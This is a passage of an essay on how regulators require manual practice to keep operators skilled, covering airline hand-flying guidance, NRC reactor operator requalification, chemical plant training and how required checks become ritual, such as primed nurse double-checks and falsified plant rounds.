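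The auditors cited the 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 accident in San Francisco as an example of what can happen to pilots who usually fly with automation. The accident only partly supports the case for manual practice. The NTSB found that the crew misunderstood the automation, let the speed fall because they were not monitoring it properly, and then failed to abandon the landing as they should have. The airline had discouraged manual flying, and more of it might have helped. But a pilot can steer by hand while the automatic throttle controls the speed, so to practise controlling speed, the pilot has to turn off the automatic throttle as well.

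The auditors recommended that the FAA develop measures of how well pilots monitor and standards for judging whether they get enough manual practice. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but refused to base training on metrics. It accepted the recommendation on manual practice and cited the 2013 rule in response. The auditors replied that the FAA had not said how it knew the new exercises would be enough, and they left both recommendations open.

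They also complained that airlines and inspectors were still waiting for guidance on the rule. That year, Congress gave the FAA until 11 January 2017 to issue the guidance, according to the FAA's circular on upset training.

### The later advice

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), known as alert 17007, gave airlines more specific advice. It encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly entire flights where practicable. It advised that the captain decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. The alert drew on recommendations from the ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, which wanted policies to protect the manual skills of instructors and evaluators as well as ordinary pilots.

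The FAA also wanted pilots to practise with different parts of the automation turned off. They might turn off only the autopilot, keeping the flight director and automatic throttle on, or turn off all three. They might also let the autopilot steer while they control the thrust, which is directly relevant to the San Francisco accident. In the alert, the FAA cites the NASA study by Casner and colleagues and agrees that manual flight involves more than motor skill. But it counts flying with the flight director on as manual flight, so a pilot could follow the advice and still get no practice in deciding what pitch to set.

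In January 2022, the FAA applied for approval to survey airlines about their response to the alert. *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* would collect up to 972 responses from managers of operations, training and safety. The FAA explained that airlines do not publish their policies and that no other source had the information. MITRE, which was to run the survey, drafted questions asking safety managers what had changed, how long it had taken and what data they had used to judge the effect. Managers could report whether their airline had a new policy, but their answers would be weaker evidence of whether its pilots flew any better.

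That November, the FAA issued a much longer circular, *Flightpath Management* (2022), or AC 120-123, which it lists as active. This circular has no legal force either. In it, the FAA cites operational data showing that pilots fly by hand for only a small part of the average flight, usually just take-off and landing. The FAA warns that policies requiring too much automation may damage manual skills. It also asks airlines to support pilots on long flights with extra crew, who may spend much of the flight away from the controls, and to help people regain their skills after an absence.

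The FAA also acknowledges in the circular that many of the required exercises are "well-known and repetitive", so performing them well may not show a pilot's skill in other situations. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach that the pilot flies by hand from 20 miles out, with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. It reports that manual errors in abnormal events tend to be connected with poor cognitive skill, which agrees with what Casner's pilots did without their navigation computer.

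EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, took a similar but more cautious position. It published a safety bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013), a few months after the first American alert and revised it in June 2025. Neither version is mandatory. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) notes that some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA thinks the FAA's circular leaves room for extensive hand-flying on normal flights. It wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first, write them into their manuals, and use recorded flight data to watch for larger or more frequent deviations. It judged that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.

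### Whether to set a quota

Alert 17007 also advises airlines against quotas for manual flying (the FAA's example is at least 10 hours a month) "unless based on scientific evidence". The 2022 circular keeps this advice and specifies that the evidence should be "validated". The FAA gives little explanation beyond saying that the captain should be free to weigh the circumstances, but there are good arguments for its position.

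Nobody knows how much manual practice is enough. Findings on skill decay vary widely with the task and how well the person learned it. Haslbeck and Hoermann linked recent practice to accuracy but did not find a sufficient amount.

Hours are also a poor measure of practice. A pilot who holds a steady climb by hand for half an hour adds more to his total than one who flies a difficult ten-minute approach on raw data. In the Flight Safety Foundation's experiment, 80% of the 30 pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a scale where they needed a 4. They may have overstated how much they practised, or practised with the flight director on and then flown the test without it. If the second explanation is right, the pilots could have met an hourly quota while losing the skill of flying without the flight director.

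A single monthly quota of hand-flying hours would affect airlines very differently. A short-haul pilot with 20 flights a month could reach 10 hours by hand-flying for half an hour on each. The Air France pilot flying had made only 16 landings in six months. Even if he had made as many take-offs, and had flown by hand for half an hour after each take-off and before each landing, he would have averaged less than three hours a month. He could not have made up the rest in cruise, where the airspace rules call for the autopilot. A quota could also push a pilot who was short of hours at the end of the month to fly by hand in bad weather or heavy traffic.

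These objections apply mostly to a quota in hours. A regulator could instead require a few raw-data approaches every few months and let pilots who fell short complete them in a simulator. Licensing rules already contain something like a quota, since pilots need recent experience to stay qualified.

There are also reasons to make practice compulsory. Voluntary practice may not reach the people who need it, as the naval warfare experiment suggested, and managers who forbid hand-flying can stop even pilots who want to practise. Respondents to an airline survey said that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a report in the aviation training press.

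The FAA's demand for scientific evidence is hard to reconcile with its simulator rule, whose 24-month interval it chose largely to fit the training programme. Caution is easier to justify in passenger service, where a badly chosen number could add danger as well as cost. But the FAA's "unless" leaves the matter open, and an airline could collect the evidence. It could assign similar pilots to different numbers of raw-data approaches, then test them in a simulator after six months without telling them what to expect. Until someone does this, there is no good basis for a minimum of 10 hours a month, or for assuming that pilots get enough practice without one.

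### Practising with passengers aboard

The main objection to practicing hand-flying on passenger flights is that the passengers bear the risk. Automation usually flies more precisely. Hand-flying also takes up the flying pilot's attention and adds to the work of the other pilot, who must monitor both the flying and the traffic.

Sunjoo Advani, president of the consultancy International Development of Technology, analyzed flight data from one airline outside Europe. Halldale reports that Advani found 25 to 30% of pilots began to use the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings did not necessarily count as bad. Advani also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level by hand when asked to switch off the automation.

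The rudder data suggest that hand-flying can be less safe than it should be. But they don't show that more practice is dangerous, because pilots normally have to disconnect the autopilot to land anyway. If an airline forbids hand-flying until the last moment, its pilots will still have to take over manually, with less time to settle and less recent experience. The analysis also didn't compare accidents or serious incidents at airlines with different policies.

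Supporters of manual practice reply that it can take place in good conditions, with a second pilot watching and the autopilot available, whereas a real failure may come at night in bad weather. Advani argues that simulators can't replace flying in service, because they are forgiving and lack real traffic, fatigue and surprise. He is probably right about traffic and fatigue, but pilots who choose to fly by hand on a clear day don't practice responding to surprise either.

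The comparison can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that a pilot flies n approaches a year by hand for practice, and that each one adds a probability r of an accident. He also has to take over from failed automation f times a year, and practice reduces the chance that he will then have an accident from p₀ to p₁. Practice makes flying safer overall if

n · r < f · (p₀ − p₁)

In an invented example, a pilot flies 20 practice approaches a year and has one real takeover every ten years, and practice cuts the chance of an accident during a takeover from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Practice then prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.0005, or 0.00005, accidents a year, so it is worthwhile if each approach adds a risk below 0.0000025, or 1 in 400,000. An airline would have to fly many hundreds of thousands of practice approaches before its accident record could show whether it met that condition.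 The benefit is no easier to measure, because real takeovers are rare and nobody knows how much practice improves them.

Airlines therefore have to rely on smaller deviations in recorded flight data, as EASA recommends. This monitoring can discourage the practice it is meant to make safer. In Advani's survey of 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both figures), respondents said pilots avoided hand-flying because they feared exceeding the limits and showing up in the data. Most respondents favoured practice in service, but they disagreed about whether any of it should be compulsory. They were training managers and chief pilots describing their own airlines, so the survey is better evidence of what managers think than of how well pilots fly. If the fear is common, an airline that encourages manual practice needs to assure pilots that it won't treat an ordinary practice error as misconduct.

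### Prescribed tasks or general competencies

Both the simulator rule and a quota depend on a regulator being able to name the tasks pilots should practise. Supporters of competency-based training and assessment think training shouldn't start from a list of tasks, because aircraft have become so complex that pilots can't rehearse every failure. They think instructors should instead develop and grade abilities that apply to many failures.

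Under the usual scheme, an instructor grades nine competencies: manual control of the flight path, automated control of the flight path, procedures, knowledge, communication, leadership and teamwork, workload management, situational awareness, and problem solving and decisions. Each has a list of observable behaviours. For workload management, these include delegating tasks, checking that someone has done them and recovering from interruptions. An instructor who might once have said only that a take-off went badly can then tell the pilot that he communicated badly during it.

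Europe's binding rules allow evidence-based training for airline crews. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) includes a rule on this training (ORO.FC.231) and another on how national authorities approve and oversee the programmes. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation trade publication, three quarters of national regulators allow some competency-based pilot training. ICAO introduced a licence based on competency-based training in 2006 and has since published standards for recurrent training. Boeing, which sells pilot training, uses the competency-based approach with about 60 customers and wants it to be more widely accepted.

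The United States has held back from full competency-based training, and the FAA isn't convinced that it works better than conventional training. Since 1990, the FAA has offered airlines a voluntary alternative to its standard training requirements, in which they use data to adjust the curriculum and combine technical with management skills. The FAA regards this alternative as support for the principles of competency-based training. In November 2023, the FAA's research advisory committee warned that airlines might lose valuable parts of existing training, and that treating knowledge as a competency could harm the development of critical skills. EASA added knowledge to ICAO's original eight competencies, according to its *Appendix to Opinion No 08/2019 (A)* (2019).

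At ICAO's Assembly in 2025, the United States presented a paper with the International Federation of Airline Pilots' Associations as co-sponsor. They argued that there were "no comparative trials against conventional training" and no data showing that the competency scheme was at least as good. They also said the grading was too complex, because instructors within a single airline may give different grades for the same behaviour.

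Mike Miller, who directs commercial training engineering at Boeing's services division, told FlightGlobal that a pilot who manages his workload well during an electrical or hydraulic fault should be able to do the same in a failure nobody has imagined. This is the main argument for the other side. It is plausible, but it depends on skills carrying over from one problem to another, which happened in the naval warfare experiment but not in the life support system experiment. General abilities probably exist, but an instructor who sees a pilot handle one fault well can't be sure how he will handle a different one.

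Prescribed training has the same difficulty more obviously, as the Air France pilots' exercise in unreliable airspeed showed. But motor skill needs repetition, and good teamwork can't replace it. If manual flying becomes one grade among nine, an airline might reduce pilots' time at the controls without anyone noticing, unless it also keeps a minimum number of manual exercises. The two methods are compatible to that extent, because a regulator can require a hand-flown approach and let the instructor vary what goes wrong during it.

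The FAA accepted its committee's advice to study the question and told FlightGlobal it intended to begin in 2026. A study that compared only grades would be hard to interpret, because competency-trained and conventionally trained pilots would have practised for different kinds of grading. A fairer study would give both groups equal simulator time, then present them with a failure neither had practised and measure how they flew the aircraft.

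## Required control manipulations in nuclear and other process plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the people who work the controls of commercial reactors, allows training to be based on either prescribed tasks or general competencies. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes a long list of tasks that operators must perform to stay qualified, but a plant can ask to replace the list with a training programme of its own design.

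These tasks are usually called control manipulations. In Part 55, "controls" means equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or shrinking. Operators change reactivity by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons. They can also adjust the boron in the cooling water in a pressurised water reactor, or the rate of water flow through the core in a boiling water reactor.

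### Twenty-seven tasks

Section 55.59 requires every operator to complete a requalification programme, the nuclear version of recurrent training. Each programme lasts at most two years, and the next must follow promptly. The section lists 27 tasks, though some don't apply to every plant design. Operators perform 12 of the tasks every year and the other 15 every two years.

| How often | Kind of task | Examples |
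|---|---|---|
| Every year | Normal operation | Starting the reactor; shutting it down; controlling feedwater by hand during start-up and shutdown; changing power by at least 10% with manual rod control |
| Every year | Faults | Loss of coolant; loss of electrical power; loss of feedwater |
| Every two years | Faults | A control rod in the wrong position; a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown); failure of an automatic control system that affects reactivity; failure of a nuclear instrument |

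Feedwater is the water the plant turns into steam. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the water that cools the core escapes, for instance through a broken pipe.

Six of the 27 tasks are normal operations and the rest are faults or their consequences, whereas most of the exercises in the American airline rule are about handling the aircraft. A reactor operator who loses feedwater has to recognise what has happened and choose the right procedure before acting, so the nuclear tasks exercise cognitive skill more directly. That is probably the right emphasis, since cognitive skill seems to need more frequent practice. But Part 55 does not link the one-year and two-year intervals to any measurement of how quickly operators lose these skills.

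Operators may use a simulator for any task they don't perform at the plant. Most of the faults have to be simulated, because creating them in a working reactor, for example by draining its coolant, would be dangerous. The simulator must behave broadly like the plant and have a similar layout of controls and instruments.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, senior operators, who are also licensed to direct other operators, get credit for a required task whether they work the controls themselves or direct someone else who does. They can't rely on directing alone, because they must also pass an annual operating test that can include working the controls. But the test covers only a sample of tasks, so a senior operator might go a long time without performing a particular one. Bainbridge warned that the supervisor whom an operator calls for help would also be out of practice, and giving credit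 for directing makes that more likely.

The NRC is stricter with people who apply for a senior licence without having been operators first. They must work the controls themselves, and supervising doesn't count, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of staff answers to industry questions. The difference makes sense if directing a task is enough to maintain a skill that someone has already learned. Directing requires a person to follow the state of the plant and decide what to do next, so it probably maintains much of the cognitive skill, but it can't do much for the motor skill.

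### Plants that replace the list

The list is the default, but the NRC may instead approve a programme based on what it calls a systems approach to training. The plant analyses the operators' jobs, derives learning objectives from the analysis, designs training to meet them, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training according to how people then perform at work. In 1987, the NRC let plants choose an accredited programme of this kind, and most did.

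Most American plants do not have to follow the most explicit manual practice requirement in process control item by item. Their training programmes resemble the competency-based training that airlines and regulators are still debating, but start from an analysis of the job instead of a general set of abilities. A plant can spend more time on tasks that its own operators have performed badly, or on newly installed equipment. However, the regulator has to judge a whole programme, which is harder than checking whether operators have performed 27 tasks.

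The NRC has kept one part of the older approach by requiring each plant to record the manipulations each individual has performed. Some people in the industry objected. One questioner told the NRC that its staff had indicated in 1989 that counting manipulations was a thing of the past, that teamwork and communication now mattered most, and that the industry seemed to be returning to the early 1980s. The questioner added that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, did not require plants to track manipulations by individual.

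The NRC replied that manipulations are individual training and that plants should not confuse them with the tasks a crew performs together in a test. When an operator renews his licence, a plant representative must also state that the operator has completed the programme, which would be difficult without individual records. The NRC has the better argument, because a crew can start up a reactor smoothly even if one member has not touched the controls, and this would matter if he later had to operate them himself.

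### Counting a manipulation

Applicants for a first licence must perform at least five significant control manipulations, but the count can be disputed. In 1997 NRC inspectors found that the Pilgrim plant had miscounted by treating a single 30% power reduction as three 10% reductions, and so as three of the required five manipulations. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-67* (1997), two applicants had not met the requirement, and the NRC withheld licences until the plant had sent revised applications. Pilgrim's managers had asked other plants what they did and reported a wide range of interpretations.

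The notice repeated earlier guidance on how to count.

| What the applicant does | Significant manipulations |
|---|---|
| Changes power by 30% on one shift with one kind of control | 1 |
| Lowers power from 100% to 95%, then raises it to 100% | 1 |
| Lowers power by 10%, holds it there for other work, then raises it by 10% later in the shift | 2 |
| Changes power by 50% in a short time with two kinds of control | 2 |

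The guidance gives more credit for separate operations and for different controls than for a bigger change in power. This is reasonable, because an applicant who continues a reduction from 90% to 70% is mostly repeating what they have just done. But the count is still a rough measure of experience. The NRC expects variety in the manipulations but does not require it, so in principle five power changes made with boron could be enough.

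Since 2001, applicants have been able to perform these manipulations on a simulator that closely matches the plant. A power change on the simulator must be at least 10%. On the real plant it may be smaller, as long as the applicant can clearly see its effect, because the NRC doesn't want trainees to disturb the reactor more than necessary. Practicing hand-flying on passenger flights raises the same problem.

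The five manipulations have no expiry date. If an operator gives up his licence and later applies again at the same plant, the NRC will generally accept the ones he performed the first time, provided that the plant's approved programme sets no time limit of its own, the plant has kept the evidence, and it explains why any major changes to the reactor or its procedures don't matter. This treats the experience as a permanent qualification, although the skill will have faded. Any loss has to be detected later, in training or in the licensing examination.

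### One operator's two years

If every task on the list applied to her reactor, an operator at a plant that still follows the list would perform the 12 annual tasks twice and the other 15 once during a two-year programme, for a total of 39. At one plant that wrote to the NRC, each crew had a training week about every five weeks. On that schedule, she would have about 20 training weeks over the two years and perform about two tasks in each. One simulator session could include several tasks.

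Near the middle of the requalification programme, a licensed operator takes an operating test. In one part, she carries out single tasks, some of them outside the control room, while an examiner watches. In the other, she and her crew deal with a series of events in the simulator. Near the end, she takes another operating test and a written examination on subjects such as reactor theory, instruments, radiation safety and emergency procedures. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the procedure its inspectors follow, describes this schedule as typical. If she fails a test, she stays off licensed duties until she has had more training and passed a new one.

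Between training weeks, operators must work enough shifts to keep their licences active. Section 55.53 requires at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter in a position that requires a licence. Operators who miss the minimum must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before they can return to duty alone. Those hours must include a full plant tour and shift handovers, which should help them catch up on the plant's current condition.

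Over the two years, the plant would have a record of the operator completing 39 tasks, two operating tests, a written examination and at least 40 twelve-hour shifts. Unless it has been falsified, this record is good evidence that she has kept in contact with the job. It is weaker evidence of how well she could handle a fault on an ordinary night between training weeks.

The NRC defines "annual" so that an operator's successive annual tests can be up to 729 days apart, though it encourages plants to hold them about 12 months apart. In its example, a plant whose programme runs from July 2023 to June 2025 could test an operator in December 2023 and then not again until June 2025, 18 months later.

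The rule on shifts has a similar gap. An operator who worked five 12-hour shifts at the start of January and five more at the end of June would satisfy it for both quarters, despite spending more than five months away from the controls in between. The NRC was asked about a new senior operator who receives his licence on 1 January, has not stood a training watch for the previous 12 weeks, and first takes duty on 20 June. It answered that his licence would still be active on that day, although he would have gone more than eight months without a control-room shift. He would have passed the licensing examination during that time and would presumably have had some requalification training.

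### What the tests and shifts can miss

A shift counts if the operator held a position and was responsible for its duties, whether or not she moved any controls. When a reactor runs steadily at full power, she may have little reason to move them. Following the state of the plant is useful practice, but it falls far short of Bainbridge's proposal that operators have some hands-on control in every shift.

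The form for renewing a licence gives the NRC little more information. Operators report how many hours they have worked at the plant during the six-year licence, but the NRC reduced the possible answers to fewer than 100, between 100 and 1,000, or more than 1,000. An operator who worked the minimum of seven 8-hour shifts in each of the 24 quarters would reach 1,344 hours and give the same answer as a colleague who had worked full time.

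The operating test is better evidence of skill, because someone watches the operator do the work. But when the NRC conducts the test itself, an individual normally passes the simulator part if the crew performs satisfactorily, and plants may grade their own tests the same way. This makes sense for emergencies, which crews handle together, and the single tasks check each person separately. Still, the simulator part may hide an individual's weakness, because a good crew could compensate for a member who was slow to diagnose a fault, much as a good copilot can for a captain.

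Familiar questions can also inflate the results. Plants test their crews in different weeks, so operators could learn from colleagues what the test covers. The NRC has not set a firm limit on how many items a plant may reuse. If more than half of the questions in a written examination come from earlier examinations in the same round of testing, inspectors check whether the average score rises from one crew to the next. The NRC applies the same approach to operating tests. It also advises against reusing any item from a failed test in the retake, because the retake would then be "little more than a review".

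In four of the ten single tasks in the tests for new licences, the normal method does not work or something else differs from what the applicant expects. One questioner objected that so many complications would teach operators to expect the controls to fail, writing, "I expect our plant to operate every time." The NRC answered that its tests must not become predictable and must separate safe applicants from unsafe ones. The life support experiment, in which missed alarms during training made people check more, supports the NRC. However, plants do not have to include the same share of tasks with complications when they retest licensed operators each year.

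At most sites, inspectors observe real work in the control room about four times a year, for 16 hours in total, and choose busy or risky periods such as start-ups and changes in power. Every two years, at least two examiners also review the plant's tests, its simulator and the records of one full crew. If more than 20% of individuals or crews fail, the NRC treats this as a deficiency in the operators' knowledge and abilities. At a plant with five crews, one crew could fail in the simulator without exceeding the limit, though it would still need more training and another test.

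These checks are more thorough than anything the auditors found in American airlines' policies on manual flying, but they mostly measure operators' skill during training periods. A plant could learn more about skill decay by giving each operator one unannounced task at the start of a training week, before any revision, and comparing the results with the time since the operator last practised that task. Plants already record both tests and manipulations for each person, so this would require little new equipment or paperwork.

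### Chemical and oil plants

Chemical and oil companies in the United States have much more freedom. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires refresher training for people who operate highly hazardous processes at least every three years, and more often if necessary. The training is meant to ensure that they understand and follow the current operating procedures. Employers choose the frequency in consultation with the operators and must record how they checked that each person understood the training. The rule doesn't list any operations that people must perform by hand, so a company could meet much of it in a classroom.

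In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive expects companies at major hazard sites to identify safety-critical tasks, including rare and abnormal operations as well as routine ones, and to make sure that staff are competent to do them. It largely leaves the choice of tasks and intervals to the company.

This freedom makes sense because chemical plants differ far more from one another than reactors do. A national list that suited a refinery would be of little use to a company making pesticides. But the freedom also lets companies cut training, which is an easy expense to drop when nothing has gone wrong for years.

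The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows what may happen when operators get too little practice. It killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators starting up a processing unit had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, until the tower overflowed. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, found that BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight and that operators had no simulator on which to practise start-ups and other rare, dangerous operations.

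The accident is better evidence of missing practice than of skill decay, since nobody had measured the operators' earlier skill. Even well-practised operators would have struggled, because an instrument wrongly showed the level in the tower falling, an alarm failed, and the crew was exhausted after weeks of 12-hour shifts. Still, an operator who had practised start-ups might have noticed that liquid was going in and none was coming out. Start-up is the first item on the NRC's list, and operators at nuclear plants that follow the list must do it every year.

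Start-up skills are particularly hard to maintain because a plant that runs well seldom needs to be started. Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, two German psychologists, have studied how people can retain such skills. In their experiments, participants learned to start up and run a simulated process plant, went for a period without practice, and then did it again. Kluge and Frank compared several kinds of refresher, including mental rehearsal and testing, and found that hands-on practice worked best.

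Hands-on practice probably does better partly because a person at the controls sees at once when a step is wrong or badly timed. Someone who rehearses mentally can repeat a mistake without noticing, and a written test may show that he remembers the steps but not whether he can carry them out. Hands-on practice also most resembles the final task, which gives it an advantage in any such comparison. Mental rehearsal and written tests are still useful because they are cheap enough for a company to use between simulator sessions.

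The participants were students who had only recently learned the simulated plant. They would probably forget the procedure faster than professional operators, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often a refinery should schedule practice. The experiments are more useful for choosing between kinds of practice, since feedback from the controls should help professionals too. But experienced operators may get more out of mental rehearsal than students do, because they know the plant much better.

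### Plants that depend less on their operators

Engineers can also try to design a plant that stays safe even if its operators do nothing. The NRC now has a separate set of rules, Part 53, under which it licenses the operators of such plants differently. The text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, divides commercial nuclear plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", as its name suggests, relies on people for some of its response to accidents. A plant counts as a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if the NRC is satisfied that its design meets five criteria for doing without their help.

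Plants that depend on their operators have a system much like the existing one, with separate licences for operators and senior operators, requalification, and a programme to maintain proficiency. Self-reliant plants have shorter rules in place of those on individual applications, medical requirements, and the issue and renewal of licences. They use a single kind of licence, which allows a "generally licensed reactor operator" both to work the controls and to direct others.

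Under the lighter rules, a self-reliant plant must still have enough of these operators to monitor its reactors continuously. They must be able to receive plant data, send out maintenance staff and carry out their part of the emergency plan. They must also be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. The plant also needs a training, examination and proficiency programme for them, which the NRC approves when it licenses the plant.

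Part 53 also addresses one of Bainbridge's oldest complaints, that designers automate what they can and leave operators with whatever remains. Every applicant has to explain which safety functions depend on human action, which on automation, and which on passive features or the reactor's inherent characteristics. This should at least make designers decide what role the operators will have. CustomsMobile lists the requirement for both classes of plant.

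The case for designing plants to rely less on operator skill is strong where the safety feature is simple. If cooling water flows into the reactor by gravity, nobody has to remember how to start a pump, so skill decay matters much less. Money spent on such a feature protects the plant on every shift, while training has to be repeated for each new operator.

Designers have to foresee the accident. If they miss something, the operators may be the only people able to respond, and they will have had less reason to practise. They might also have less ordinary work to learn from. Part 53 defines load following as a plant automatically changing its output in response to outside signals. At such a plant, the power changes that now help trainees earn a licence would happen without their involvement. Part 53 requires that someone with engineering training be available to help the crew in situations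 that procedures and training don't cover. An engineer can help with the diagnosis, but the operators would still have to carry out the response.

The NRC is also revising many of its other rules. President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" in May 2025. Power Magazine describes a proposal that combines 17 changes, mainly to Parts 50 and 52, which govern plant licensing. The NRC unveiled its proposed reform of reactor licensing on 1 July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Neither account mentions changes to operator licensing under Part 55. On 16 July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still contained all 27 manipulations and the minimum number of shifts.

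## How required practice becomes ritual, and how to test for it

Ritual compliance means performing and recording a required task without the mental work it was meant to ensure. A record of 39 completed tasks doesn't show whether the reactor operator thought hard about each one. Bainbridge gave a small example of ritual compliance when she noted that operators can write down readings without noticing them. It doesn't have to involve dishonesty, because people can follow a rule exactly and believe in it but still get very little practice from it.

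### Exercises that people can predict

Before his team watched 747 pilots struggle to navigate by radio beacon, Stephen Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well 18 working 747 pilots handled emergencies in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly to each emergency when it matched their training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

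The pilots evidently knew the right responses, since they could give them when the emergency took its usual form. They had more trouble recognising which emergency they were in. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail practises only the steps after the diagnosis. Geven thought that pilots must learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills leave this out. The Air France crew's exercise in unreliable airspeed had the same weakness.

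Some of the difference may arise simply because an emergency in an unfamiliar form is probably harder for anyone, however they trained. These researchers did not compare pilots who had trained in different ways.

Exercises become predictable for good reasons. A check that is the same for everyone is fair and easy to grade, and an instructor with a fixed syllabus and four hours of simulator time has little room for variety. Inside Science reported that pilots also learn the pattern of a session and can often guess what will happen next.

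### Double checks that are not independent

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the first nurse gives them, because two people working separately are less likely to make the same mistake. Although this is checking rather than practice, the second nurse is in much the same position as an operator who reviews a machine's conclusion, since both are supposed to work out for themselves an answer that already exists.

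Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, wants hospitals to stop requiring most of these checks. Much of her case rests on a study she and her colleagues carried out at a children's hospital in Sydney. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required independent checks for most medicines and included a flow chart of who should do what. Nurses were not to share details of the medicine before or during the check.

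Nurses had to double-check 3,563 of the doses, and did so independently for 36 (1%). Another 92.5% got what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something about what she should find, such as the name of the drug. The remaining checks were incomplete or did not happen.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double checks | 36 | 7 |
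| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without a complete double check | 71 | 37 |

The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except bad timing. This broad definition helps to explain why there were so many errors. Where the hospital required a check, the researchers found no association between checking and errors, even after adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions. The odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Nurses hardly ever did an independent check, so the study also can't show whether independent checks work.

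Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nearly all of these checks were also primed, so a lack of independence can't fully explain why the required checks did so little. Perhaps colleagues check more carefully when a nurse asks because she is worried about a calculation than when she asks because the policy requires it. Nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful in other ways, and the medicines that didn't require a check were generally less dangerous.

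Westbrook and her colleagues later tested independent checks directly, by planting errors in medicines that 82 nurses gave in a simulation. In her article, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to find these errors in pairs than alone. This seems to refer to the performance of an individual nurse within the pair, because the pairs as a whole found 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for nurses working alone. The independent check did help, then, though less than one might hope. If each nurse in a pair finds 66% and they miss errors independently of each other, the pair should find

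1 − (1 − 0.66)² ≈ 88%

The gap between 78% and 88% may come from social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task. It may also arise because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from the independent check, finding 63% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs. Less experienced nurses found 73% alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that was not significant.

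*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found some benefit from double-checking, but most nurses in both groups missed the planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check identified them, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group.

The nurses in Sydney may have ignored a clear policy because they lacked the time to follow it. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average, or about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on why nurses skip these checks, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Nurses in the simulation told the researchers that they couldn't do independent checks on a busy ward. When a rule requires more time than people have, they may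 keep the part that others can see, which here was the presence of a second nurse.

One American children's intensive care unit dropped its mandatory checks for high-risk medicines. Researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. One would expect this result if the checks had become a ritual, though other changes during that time could have hidden a small harm.

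### Records without the work

The nurses in Sydney usually carried out some kind of check, but some nuclear plant workers did not even go to the equipment they were supposed to inspect. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the security computer's list of doors opened with the operator's key card. The operator had marked some areas "SAT" (satisfactory) without entering them.

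The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) describes similar discoveries at two other plants, Millstone and Oyster Creek. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, two technicians did not properly follow the procedure for testing part of the reactor shutdown system and made up the data. Random checks at a fifth plant, Haddam Neck, found no discrepancies.

The NRC then had its inspectors investigate the problem nationwide. In October 1993 it reported, in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)*, that about 30 sites had at least one discrepancy between the door records and the logs. This doesn't tell us how common the practice was, because one bad entry was enough to count and some plants searched much harder than others. The plants' findings about the causes are more useful. Some operators thought a signature meant only that somebody had done the round. When operators had to do two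 rounds in a shift, they were generally rigorous on the first and much less so on the second. At one plant, managers discovered that operators could not reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they repeatedly had to put on and take off protective clothing.

Twenty-four years after the first notice, operators at Vogtle were skipping rounds again. The NRC (2018) found that at least 13 operators had skipped rounds between August and October 2016 and entered data to show that they had done them, and it proposed a fine of $145,000. It knew of no equipment problems missed as a result. This is reassuring about the plant, but it also suggests how the habit survives. An operator who skips a round saves an hour and nearly always finds the next day that nothing has gone wrong.

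People have also falsified training and its results. A court convicted two former security contractors at the Limerick plant of falsifying security training records (NRC, 1987). The NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-69* concerns a felony conviction for cheating on reactor operators' requalification tests. The company, General Public Utilities Nuclear, disciplined the people involved and tightened exam security.

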